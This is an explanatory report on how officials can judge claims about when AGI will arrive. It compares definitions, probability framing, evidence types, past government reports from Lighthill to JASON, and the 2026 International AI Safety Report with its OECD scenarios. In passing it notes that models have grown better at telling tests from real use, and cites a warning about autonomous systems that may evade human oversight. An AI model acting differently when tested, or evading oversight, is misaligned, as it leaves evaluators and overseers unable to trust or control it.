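# Independent assessments governments use to check industry claims about when advanced AI will arrive

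## What officials are trying to check, and with what kinds of evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, recalling information and learning. The companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, say they aim to build AGI, and several of their leaders say it is only a few years away. Governments do not train frontier systems and cannot easily check that claim. Many officials therefore turn to independent assessments, which are judgments of AI progress by bodies that do not develop frontier AI: scientific panels, government foresight teams, testing institutes and groups of forecasters.

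An official in an education ministry might hear from the head of an AI company that AGI is two or three years away. If that is right, the ministry needs to rewrite its teacher-training plan, which runs to 2035, now. If it is wrong, rewriting the plan wastes money and tries people's patience. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors: underestimating capabilities that emerge quickly, and overreacting to technical advances that never turn into practical uses. The official has to work out what the company head has claimed before deciding whether to plan around the date.

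In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. He is now chief scientist of Google's parent company Alphabet and chairs DeepMind's board, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). His estimate is one well-placed person's judgment, with no probability and no method that an outsider could rerun. Hassabis presumably knows of work that officials have not seen, but he also works for a company that sells AI. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology more seriously, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His estimate was five to ten years as recently as January 2026, according to a quotation in *Sir Demis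 Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He may still be right, but officials can check little in the statement itself, so they have to examine how he defines AGI and what other evidence bears on his estimate.

### What has to arrive

An arrival date is the year by which someone expects AI to reach a stated level of capability. The date means almost nothing unless the forecaster gives both that level and a probability.

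When advanced AI counts as having arrived depends on the level of performance required, and two current definitions differ in how precisely they specify it. The glossary of the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines AGI as human-level or higher performance "across most cognitive tasks". It doesn't specify which humans set the level, how many tasks make up "most", or what the system may cost to run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) specifies all three. It requires a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The institute surveys experts and forecasters,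 and its question adds a further condition by asking when more than half of its own panel will agree that such a system exists.

Suppose a company releases a system in 2029 that does most office work as well as a typical employee but is worse than good tax lawyers and structural engineers at their jobs. The system would count as AGI under the Government Office for Science's definition but not under the institute's, and one that met the institute's definition could still be months or decades away. Two bodies could therefore publish dates many years apart even if they agreed on every technical fact.

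The threshold can also change within a single document. In an annex, the Government Office for Science cites a stricter definition from Morris and colleagues, under which AGI can perform *any* cognitive task that a human can. A Forecasting Research Institute footnote replaces the 90th-percentile professional with "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An official who copies a date into a briefing should also copy the exact definition the forecasters were given, not a summary of it.

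A low bar does not explain why Hassabis gives a much earlier date than the institute's panel. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gives his definition of AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities. In the January remarks that Marcus quotes, he also asked for a new theory of physics on the order of general relativity, a new genre of art, and the physical skill of an athlete. On creativity and physical skill, this is a higher bar than the institute's.

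Some officials need to assess when AI will become transformative, meaning that its effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. A system that is weak at half of all cognitive tasks might still automate enough research or clerical work to transform an economy. Licensing rules and high prices might also keep a system that passes every test of AGI unused for years. The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the AGI threshold, partly because there is no agreed, precise definition and partly because AI could transform society well before reaching it. That seems the right advice for a finance ministry. Hassabis treats the two ideas as one when he describes AGI as ten times the industrial revolution at ten times the speed (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial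 revolutions*).

### Possible, most likely, and as likely as not

Two outlets reported the October interview differently. Tom's Guide wrote in its headline that human-level AI "could arrive by 2028", while The Free Press Journal wrote that Hassabis "now expects" AGI within three years. A 2% chance would be enough to justify "could", but most readers would take "expects" to mean better than even odds. Verbal probabilities are also imprecise. The Decoder quotes Hassabis as saying there is a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, which might mean 60% or 90%.

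An invented example shows the differences. At the end of 2026, a forecaster assigns the following probabilities to possible arrival dates for AGI, under a fixed definition.

| Period | Chance in each single year | Chance in the whole period | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 2029 | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 2030–2034 | 4% | 20% | 38% |
| 2035–2040 | 3% | 18% | 56% |
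| 2041–2060 | 1% | 20% | 76% |
| After 2060, or never | – | 24% | 100% |

She can truthfully say that AGI is possible in 2027. Her most likely year is 2029, since she gives every other year less than a 10% chance. But she gives only an 18% chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2029, so reporting that "she thinks AGI will probably come in 2029" would badly misrepresent her view. Her median forecast, the date by which she sees a 50% chance, is the end of 2038 (38% by 2034, then 3% a year for four years). An official could therefore get 2027, 2029 or 2038 from the same forecast.

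The table also gives a fourth date, her median if AGI comes by 2060. That date is the end of 2034, because the 38% chance she gives AGI by then is half the 76% she gives it by 2060. Surveys often ask the question in this conditional form, and people tend to leave out the condition when they quote the result. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert year of 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Taking half of that 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median is later. This calculation is rough because it combines medians of separate answers.

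A group's "median forecast" is the middle answer when the organisers sort everyone's answers by date. Half the group expects a later date, and readers can't tell from the median alone how far apart the answers are.

### The evidence that stands in for the executives' word

Officials who want stronger evidence than an interview can use five kinds, most of which do not produce a date for when advanced AI will arrive.

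The most cautious kind of evidence is a synthesis of published research, in which a writing team reviews the literature and outside experts check the drafts. A synthesis can show officials which futures the research leaves open. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress to 2030 slows or plateaus, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically. But a synthesis cannot supply a date that the literature lacks, and they report "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely. Syntheses also go out of date quickly. Their February 2026 report put the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time at half an hour. By 8 May, the best measurement was three hours and six minutes, about six times as long, according to figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey write-up.

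A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future. Officials can use it to test plans, for example by asking whether a teacher-training scheme would survive a 2030 in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and what early signs of that future to watch for. A scenario doesn't help them judge whether that future will happen unless its writers attach a probability, and the Government Office for Science placed likelihoods outside the scope of its five scenarios. A set of scenarios that runs from slowdown to take-off is as consistent with the dates AI executives predict being wrong by decades as with their being right.

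Measured trends seem better suited to estimating a date. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, counted in the time a skilled person needs. The Government Office for Science cites a horizon of 12 hours at about 50% success for February 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week, 1.7 doublings away (the base-2 logarithm of 40/12), in early 2027. It would reach a working month of 167 hours in spring 2028 and a working year of 2,000 hours in mid-2030. These dates depend as much on the doubling time as on the task length. The office also gives a horizon of four minutes for March 2024. Going from four minutes to 12 hours in 23 months implies a doubling about every three months, which would bring the working year forward to around the start of 2028.

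A trend can show how fast one measured ability is growing and when it would reach a given level if the pace held, but someone still has to choose which level counts as AGI. In the original version of the model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters chose a narrower target, an "automated coder" that a leading company would value above its whole staff of human software engineers, and used time horizons to estimate when it would arrive. That choice is defensible, but it concerns only coding. The horizon figures also come from well-specified software tasks, and a system that fails half of them is some way from replacing anyone.

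Direct tests are narrower still. Evaluators give a particular model a set of tasks and record what it does, so a test can settle whether a system already has an ability that its maker claims for it. It supplies only the starting point for predicting when future abilities will arrive. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model may have trained on the test questions, which inflates its score, and that scoring 90% on a programming benchmark (a standard set of test problems) does not mean that the model can build working software. Tests can also miss abilities. Performance depends so much on the prompt and the examples that evaluators can rarely prove that a model is unable to do something, and models have become better at telling a test from real use.

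The last kind of evidence is the collected judgments of experts or forecasters. Organisers put the same question to many people, ask for probabilities, and publish the median answer and the spread. Some panels include superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Only this kind of evidence directly gives officials what they asked for, a year with a probability and a definition attached. But the answers cannot contain more knowledge than the participants have, and nobody can yet score those about 2040 or 2050. Short-range answers are easier to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 1.1 for a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, where the outcome was 1.13. On a well-known set of real software faults, forecasters expected 88% and the outcome was 80.9%. Those results are respectable,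 but they concern named benchmarks over about a year, so they are weak evidence that forecasters will be right about AGI.

### Who produces it

Governments get most of this evidence from a fairly small number of bodies.

- **International AI Safety Report:** Bengio and colleagues write this synthesis, with technical advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.
- **Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):** an intergovernmental body whose analysts wrote four scenarios of AI progress to 2030.
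- **Government Office for Science:** the UK office that supports the government's chief scientific adviser and writes scenarios for use across departments.
- **METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research):** the research organisation that measures time horizons.
- **Epoch AI:** a research institute that compiles data on computing power, benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue.
- **UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI):** safety institutes, that is, government bodies that test frontier AI systems.
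- **US intelligence agencies and the Pentagon:** they assess AI chiefly as a matter of national security and rivalry with other states.
- **Forecasting Research Institute:** it runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves.
- **Metaculus:** a public website on which anyone can enter a forecast, including a date for AGI.
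- **Congressional Research Service:** the research staff of the US Congress; in Britain, parliamentary committees do some of the same work by questioning witnesses.
- **RAND:** a US research organisation that works largely for government, and one of several think tanks that carry technical claims about AI to officials.

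## Earlier government reports on general AI and how their judgments aged

British and American authorities asked outsiders about general AI long before most of these bodies existed. Five of the reports they published between 1973 and 2021 are old enough to compare, at least in part, with what happened later.

Earlier government reports on general AI made three kinds of judgment. A date claim is a prediction that general AI will, or won't, arrive by some year. A distraction claim is advice to think about something other than general AI. A method claim sets a limit on what a technique such as search or deep learning can do. These are easy to confuse, and a wrong method claim can be mistaken for a wrong date claim.

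### Lighthill's survey of 1973

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. According to the AI pioneer John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council's head, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill to survey the field to help the council decide what to fund. Lighthill worked on fluid dynamics and said he had no previous acquaintance with AI. He spent two months reading and consulting about fifty people, including the field's leading advocates, Marvin Minsky, Donald Michie and McCarthy. The council published his survey, with replies from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

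Lighthill approved of research on practical automation and of computer models of the brain. He condemned the work on robots and general problem-solving programs that was supposed to connect the two. He wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever". Drawing on the views of people who had studied the work, he said it was unrealistic to expect highly general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the 20th century. He thought anything beyond 2000 was too uncertain to mention.

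The date was right, since nobody had built such a system by 2000. His claims about methods did much worse.

Most of Lighthill's judgments rested on what he called the combinatorial explosion. A chess player has roughly 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks three moves ahead for each side faces 30 to the sixth power, or about 730 million, lines of play. One more move for each side multiplies that by 900. Faster computers therefore help very little, and Lighthill concluded that programs succeed only when people build in detailed knowledge of one problem. He called the recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach" and thought the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted. He was also pessimistic about machine translation, citing a 1966 review by the US National Academy of Sciences that had found that enormous spending produced very little of use.

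Computers had overcome many of these limits by the time JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, published *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* in 2017. The report notes that the US Post Office had used a neural network to read handwritten digits since the 1990s, and that Google had cut its error rate on single spoken words from 23% to 8% between 2013 and 2015. Lighthill had reported that chess masters beat the best programs easily, but IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, using a modest amount of chess expertise and an enormous amount of fast search. Lighthill had described this kind of program accurately but underestimated how much faster search would improve its play.

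Lighthill's broadest claim has also proved wrong. A single language model now translates, answers questions about chemistry and completes software tasks that take a skilled person hours, without anyone programming in the rules of each subject. He was right that such a system would need a great deal of human knowledge, but he didn't foresee that it could learn this from text.

Lighthill's survey led to a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, according to an overview published with the text. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, had warned in his reply that the work Lighthill condemned was the field's basic research, and that the applied work would struggle without it. It's hard to know how much the lost decade set the field back. American laboratories didn't reach general AI by 2000 either, but a report that is right about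 the date can still lead officials to cut the wrong research.

### From "at least decades" to "far more mundane"

The next group of reports came after deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had begun to beat older methods. On 12 October 2016 the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council. The report endorsed what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades" (quoted at the time by Slator, a translation-industry news site). It defined general AI as behaviour at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks".

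It is too early to judge the White House committee's forecast. "Decades" means at least two, so the claim runs to October 2036. It could be proved wrong at any time before then, but it can't be proved right until that date. If Hassabis, who uses a similar definition, is right about 2028 or 2029, the committee will have been wrong by at least seven or eight years. If AGI arrives around 2050, the committee will have been clearly right. There is also no agreed way to tell whether AGI exists.

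JASON's study followed in January 2017. The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering commissioned it, and his office said in its brief that the Pentagon had to develop the science behind AGI. Seventeen people gave the group unclassified briefings in the summer of 2016: nine from universities, seven from government and one from Google.

JASON told its sponsor to keep AGI funding modest. It wrote that, in the middle of an AI revolution, "there are no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". The Pentagon had asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way, and JASON answered "Generally speaking, no". It also addressed reasoning in open, uncertain settings, where it credited deep learning with progress on self-driving cars but denied that this progress came from elements of general intelligence.

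"No present signs" was a defensible description of January 2017, but JASON's claim that the technologies behind the boom "may impact AGI only modestly" has aged badly. Less than six years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the most general systems of 2026 are deep neural networks. JASON even described the central technique. In a short passage on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, the group explained that a network can learn a language model by receiving a sentence word by word and predicting the next word. They suggested using the result for translation or for answering questions about the sentence, and had no means of recognising it as a sign of progress towards general AI. Companies later used next-word prediction, in a different kind of network and on vastly more text, to build general-purpose systems.

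JASON was more careful elsewhere. The group said that no machine could yet look at a photograph of a street musician and discuss whether a passer-by would put money in his bag, but that a large enough record of human activity might make this possible. Current models can discuss such a picture. JASON also argued that deep networks were hard to certify for military use because nobody could know how one would respond to every possible input, and this is still true. The group was too optimistic about self-driving cars. It wrote that policy now held them back more than technology did, but companies needed several more years of engineering before they could run driverless taxis in a handful of cities.

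In June 2017 Britain's House of Lords appointed a 13-member Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee took evidence from many witnesses and visited DeepMind and Cambridge. In *AI in the UK* (2018), it wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Its members had discussed machines far more intelligent than people, but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane". Because this judgment included no date, it counts as a claim that such machines are a distraction. The day after the report was published, a writer for The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, objected in *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) that the committee had left superintelligence out of its recommendations.

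The committee was right about the mundane risks. Its report opens with an imagined day in which an MP disputes a video of herself, an email imitates a partner's writing style, and a bank's telephone agent turns out to be software, all of which are now familiar. Its advice to leave superintelligence aside lasted less than eight years. Peers debated superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), and the House of Lords Library has briefed members on a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Peers could be worrying too much now, so this doesn't show that superintelligence is near, but it does show that Parliament's focus has started to shift.

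The committee also wanted Britain to look beyond deep learning and invest in less researched areas of AI. This was a sensible hedge for a country that couldn't outspend American companies, but it was a poor guess about where the next advances would come from.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, delivered its final report in 2021. The summary of its chapter on the intelligence agencies, *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, called for an intelligence community that was "AI-ready" by 2025, with AI built into every stage of its work. It also called for the agencies to collect more scientific and technical intelligence on what adversaries could do. The 2025 date was a target for adopting AI, and the chapter contains no estimate of when general AI might arrive that a reader in 2026 could assess.

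### Why they judged as they did

These reports mostly repeated what experts believed. Lighthill attributed his date to people who had studied the field, the White House committee adopted a consensus, and JASON quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who saw no imminent threat. Academic opinion outside government was often similar. In February 2017 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2017) called AGI "still a pipe dream". Officials had few better sources, so relying on such views wasn't careless. But the experts' knowledge of what the systems of the day could do didn't mean they knew how fast those systems would improve.

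Speakers in Parliament still attribute AGI dates to unspecified experts. On 3 February 2026, Lord Ranger of Northwood told the Lords that most experts predict AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast is later, and "most experts" is a weak basis for a date unless the speaker says which experts.

A second reason was that JASON had many trends to look at but no measure of general ability. Between 2011 and 2015, the error rate in captioning images fell from 25% to about 3%, compared with roughly 5% for people. The winning network in a yearly image-recognition contest grew from 7 layers in 2012 to 152 in 2015. But each figure described one task or one family of networks, so the Pentagon could not use them to judge how close machines were to doing most of what people do.

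In 2017, JASON also knew that larger networks and larger training sets gave better results, and that computing power limited both. Researchers then sized their networks to train in no more than two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors. JASON treated this as an engineering constraint and drew no forecast from it. It would have been more useful to ask what a company might achieve with thousands of times as much computing power, though any answer would still have been a guess.

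Lighthill also gave a whole chapter to the field's history of disappointment. JASON recounted how interest in neural networks collapsed after 1969, and how expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, spread through large companies in the 1980s and then petered out. JASON also drew on games to show that engineers kept solving tasks without the general intelligence those tasks supposedly required. In 1997 *The New York Times* suggested that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best players in the world, but it couldn't do anything else.

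By 2017 that pattern had held for decades, so JASON reasonably, but wrongly, saw deep learning as another example of it.

### Were official reports too slow, and are they still?

An official who has read this history may be tempted to conclude that government reports still underestimate the pace of AI progress, as they did before, and to move every date in a cautious 2026 assessment earlier.

The earlier reports were not consistently too cautious about AI progress. None of their predicted dates has proved wrong so far, since Lighthill's held and the White House committee's cannot be judged yet. The reports did underestimate how quickly AI methods would improve, but JASON was too optimistic about self-driving cars.

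Enthusiasts of the same period were worse guides to the date than Lighthill. He described letters from respected scientists who thought that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. An official who sided with them over Lighthill would have prepared for general AI decades too early. Lighthill was a critic and may have picked the boldest letters, but he considered these scientists able, and what they thought possible did not happen by those dates.

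The record is also very short. The White House, JASON and Lords reports came out within 18 months of one another and drew on much the same expert opinion. If that opinion was mistaken, they repeated the same mistake. With the Lighthill report, there are perhaps two separate cases, which is too few to support a general rule about official reports.

Some causes of the old errors are weaker now. Officials have a measured trend in time horizons, though it is narrow, and the British scenarios of 2023 and the interim international report of 2024 set out a range of possible futures. But governments still rely on expert opinion almost as much as they did. Officials who once extrapolated from failures can also now make the opposite mistake, by assuming that the successes of the past few years will continue at the same pace.

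The earlier reports give good reason to distrust claims that a whole approach to AI can't do something. Lighthill and JASON both had serious technical arguments, but they went wrong when they inferred such limits from what the systems of their time couldn't do. An official who reads in 2026 that language models will never manage some kind of work should ask what test supports the claim, and ask again a year later. A distant date for AGI is a separate claim, and nothing in this record shows that such dates turn out to be too late.

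| Report | Judgment | Verdict in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthill, 1973 | Date: no highly general learning system in the 20th century | Right |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Method: programs succeed only when people build in detailed knowledge of one problem | Wrong |
| White House, 2016 | Date: general AI at least decades away | Open until 2036, unless AGI arrives sooner |
| JASON, 2017 | Description: no present signs of a revolution in AGI | Defensible when written, out of date within six years |
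| JASON, 2017 | Method: deep learning may affect AGI only modestly | Wrong about how general such systems would become; open for AGI itself |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 | Distraction: the real risks and opportunities are far more mundane than superintelligence | Right about the everyday risks; peers now debate superintelligence too |
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 (intelligence chapter) | No date for general AI; a 2025 target for agencies to adopt AI | Nothing to grade on arrival |

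## The International AI Safety Report and the OECD scenarios behind it

The American and British reports of 2016 to 2018 each gave one country's view of general AI. In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 30 countries, the EU and the UN agreed to support a shared scientific review of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, as the inspiration. An interim report followed in May 2024, and full editions of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and February 2026.

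### How the report is made

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, to reviewers from civil society and industry (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decided which comments to adopt, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report. It is 220 pages long and has 1,451 references.

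The AI report is only partly comparable to the IPCC's reports. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, so its wording commits them to some extent. No government approves the AI report like this. Panel members give only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government, or even of Bengio. This arrangement makes it hard for a government to soften a finding it dislikes, but officials also can't present the report to a minister as something their own government has accepted.

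The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, though it comes close at times, such as when it calls contingency planning across several scenarios "essential".

Staff from the UK AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Montreal research institute to which Bengio belongs, run the secretariat. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publishes the report under a departmental serial number, and the Crown owns the copyright.

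### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues count 29 countries that nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition, including China, India, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The EU, the OECD and the UN bring the total to 32. Commentators often say that more than 30 countries support the edition, which slightly overstates the number.

Bengio said that American officials commented on earlier versions of the report but declined to sign the final one. The US Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had listed, did not respond when a reporter asked about the decision. *Second Key Update* (2025), a supplement from that November, still counted 30 countries, so the United States probably withdrew late.

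The missing signature does not much weaken the report as evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, because researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped to write or advise on the text, and the studies it cites are the same. The drawback is political. American officials are closer than any others to the companies whose claims need checking, and if they use the report they will be citing a document that their own government declined to back.

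### What successive editions said about pace

The interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, May 2024) drew on 75 experts, who disagreed about how fast AI would advance. In its summary, the UK government recorded support for "slow, rapid, or extremely rapid" progress. Some of the experts thought a slowdown was most likely, according to *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, by the British technology trade association techUK.

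The first full edition, which involved 96 experts, appeared in January 2025. By then, OpenAI's o3 model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, a result many experts had thought "out of reach", as Jackson reported in *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* (2025). Systems changed so quickly over the following year that Bengio's team issued two short Key Updates in late 2025 without waiting for the next edition, the first on capabilities and the second on technical safeguards.

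In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress to 2030 could "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates" or "accelerate dramatically". As in 2024, they gave three possibilities and favoured none. But the 2024 options were speeds, and the new ones are relative to a pace that is already fast, so the middle option now means fast progress. They also judged that developments since January 2025 had largely matched the rapid trajectories in their earlier range, which means an official who had planned for "slow" in 2024 would have been wrong about the next two years.

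The 2026 edition is also more specific about what each path would involve. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. If the current rate holds, Bengio and colleagues expect systems by 2030 to complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days, but they say projections for other kinds of work are scarce. Their section on 2030 doesn't use the term AGI. Its closest figure to a probability of take-off comes from a pilot survey about whether six years of progress (2018 to 2024) might soon be matched in two years. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting specialists and 8% among superforecasters.

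Some of the other numbers are inconsistent. In a summary box, Bengio and colleagues write that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. On the next page, they project growth of roughly 3,000-fold if the present trend of five times a year continues. That trend produces 125-fold growth in three years and 3,125-fold growth in five. They also write that developers could match a given capability in 2030 with 10 to 100 times less computing power if algorithms keep improving at the upper end of current estimates. The upper end is sixfold a year, which would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of almost 1,300 over four years. A reduction of 10 to 100 times fits a yearly rate of two- to threefold. Several rounds of review left both passages uncorrected, so an official who needs a figure for a briefing should take it from the underlying study.

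### The OECD's four scenarios

The futures in the 2026 edition come from a paper that the OECD published on the same day, 3 February. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and extended existing trends to construct four scenarios:

- **Progress stalls:** the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They still invent facts and need detailed instructions and checking. The historical parallel is the passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
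- **Progress slows:** AI is a useful assistant for jobs that take a person hours or days, but someone has to define the task and review important decisions. The parallel is antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s because researchers had already found the easy ones.
- **Progress continues:** AI carries out many professional projects that would take a person about a month, provided the work is entirely digital. People set the direction. The parallel is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on a chip roughly every two years.
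- **Progress accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive abilities and can pursue broad goals without supervision. Robots improve too, but mostly still lag behind people. The parallel is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster as new methods replaced old ones.

To make the scenarios comparable, Hobbs and colleagues scored each one on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial set of nine scales that researchers and psychologists had developed to compare AI with human abilities. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly human level. The metacognition scale, for example, measures how well a system checks its own reasoning and identifies gaps in its knowledge. The last row of the table gives the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate.

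| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
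| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Software time horizon, mid-2030 | – | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for 2030 are hypothetical. The scores illustrate each scenario and are not model outputs. They are useful because they separate abilities that the term "AGI" groups together. An education ministry might care most about social interaction, which stays at 3 even if rapid progress continues, and a transport ministry might care most about robotics.

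The paper also includes eight variants in which abilities develop unevenly, such as a "Forgetful AI" that reasons well but can't learn on the job. One variant is AGI, which scores 5 on every scale, including the two physical ones. This definition is stricter than the UK Government Office for Science's, which covers only cognitive tasks. Under the British definition, the accelerating scenario already includes AGI in 2030.

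The time horizons are easy to misread. Hobbs and colleagues started from a horizon of about two hours in October 2025 and, for the third scenario, doubled it every seven months, which gives about 565 hours by mid-2030. That equals 24 days only if each day is counted as 24 hours. In working time it is more than three months, so an official who reads "24 days" as about five working weeks will underestimate the horizon by a factor of three.

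The lowest figure is already out of date. For the stalled scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that horizons would double once more and then stop, which gave four hours for software in 2030. The Government Office for Science cites a horizon of about 12 hours for February 2026, the month the paper came out. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than in the scenario. The figure is out of date partly because the paper's cut-off date was October 2025, and the capability scores in the first column are older still.

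### Whom the OECD asked

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science or robotics from Europe, Asia and the Americas. They asked each one what the best systems would and would not do reliably by 2030, how much human help those systems would need, and what evidence there was for and against their predictions. A wider OECD expert group then reviewed the draft scenarios.

The interviewees' own expectations for 2030 fell within the slowing and continuing scenarios, though all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought human-level or even superintelligent systems were possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would reach human level even over decades. The last interview question was when, if ever, AI would outperform people on most relevant capabilities with little or no human input. Officials most want an answer to this question, but the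 paper contains no list of dates, only a remark that some interviewees who expect slow progress to 2030 still expect human-level systems in later decades.

The International AI Safety Report reprinted the four OECD scenarios in shortened form, without the indicator scores, the variants, or the interviewees' views on which scenarios to expect. Leaving out those views was a real loss, because they were the only sign in the OECD working paper of where informed opinion is concentrated. Readers of the better-known safety report learn that everything from stagnation to superhuman performance is plausible, but not that the experts leaned towards the middle.

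An official also should not count the two documents as independent confirmation of each other, because they share contributors and were likely to agree. Seven of the nine people interviewed for the OECD paper were Bengio himself and six senior advisers to his report, and an eighth worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which helps run the report's secretariat. Members of Bengio's writing team also commented on the OECD paper.

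### Whether so wide a range helps

The range is probably wide because little is known. The OECD's interviewees differed in their individual answers, so the width probably doesn't come only from a drafting compromise among a hundred contributors. The facts that would settle the matter are also missing. Developers have made large gains by training models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, but nobody yet knows how far those gains will carry over to work that is harder to check.

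Evidence on whether AI speeds up AI development is just as mixed. Hobbs and colleagues cite a trial in which developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company completed tasks at a 26% higher rate with AI assistance. In another, experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had helped. Developers have since replaced the tools tested in both trials, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. JASON's confident judgment in 2017 shows the risk of experts narrowing the range of possible outcomes too soon.

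The first objection to the scenarios is to the word "plausible", which Hobbs and colleagues apply to any scenario that the evidence is "insufficient to discount". A scenario with only a 2% chance can meet that standard, and the superintelligence variant counts as plausible too. Because the four scenarios appear in boxes of equal size, a busy reader may also give each a quarter of the probability, which nobody involved has argued for.

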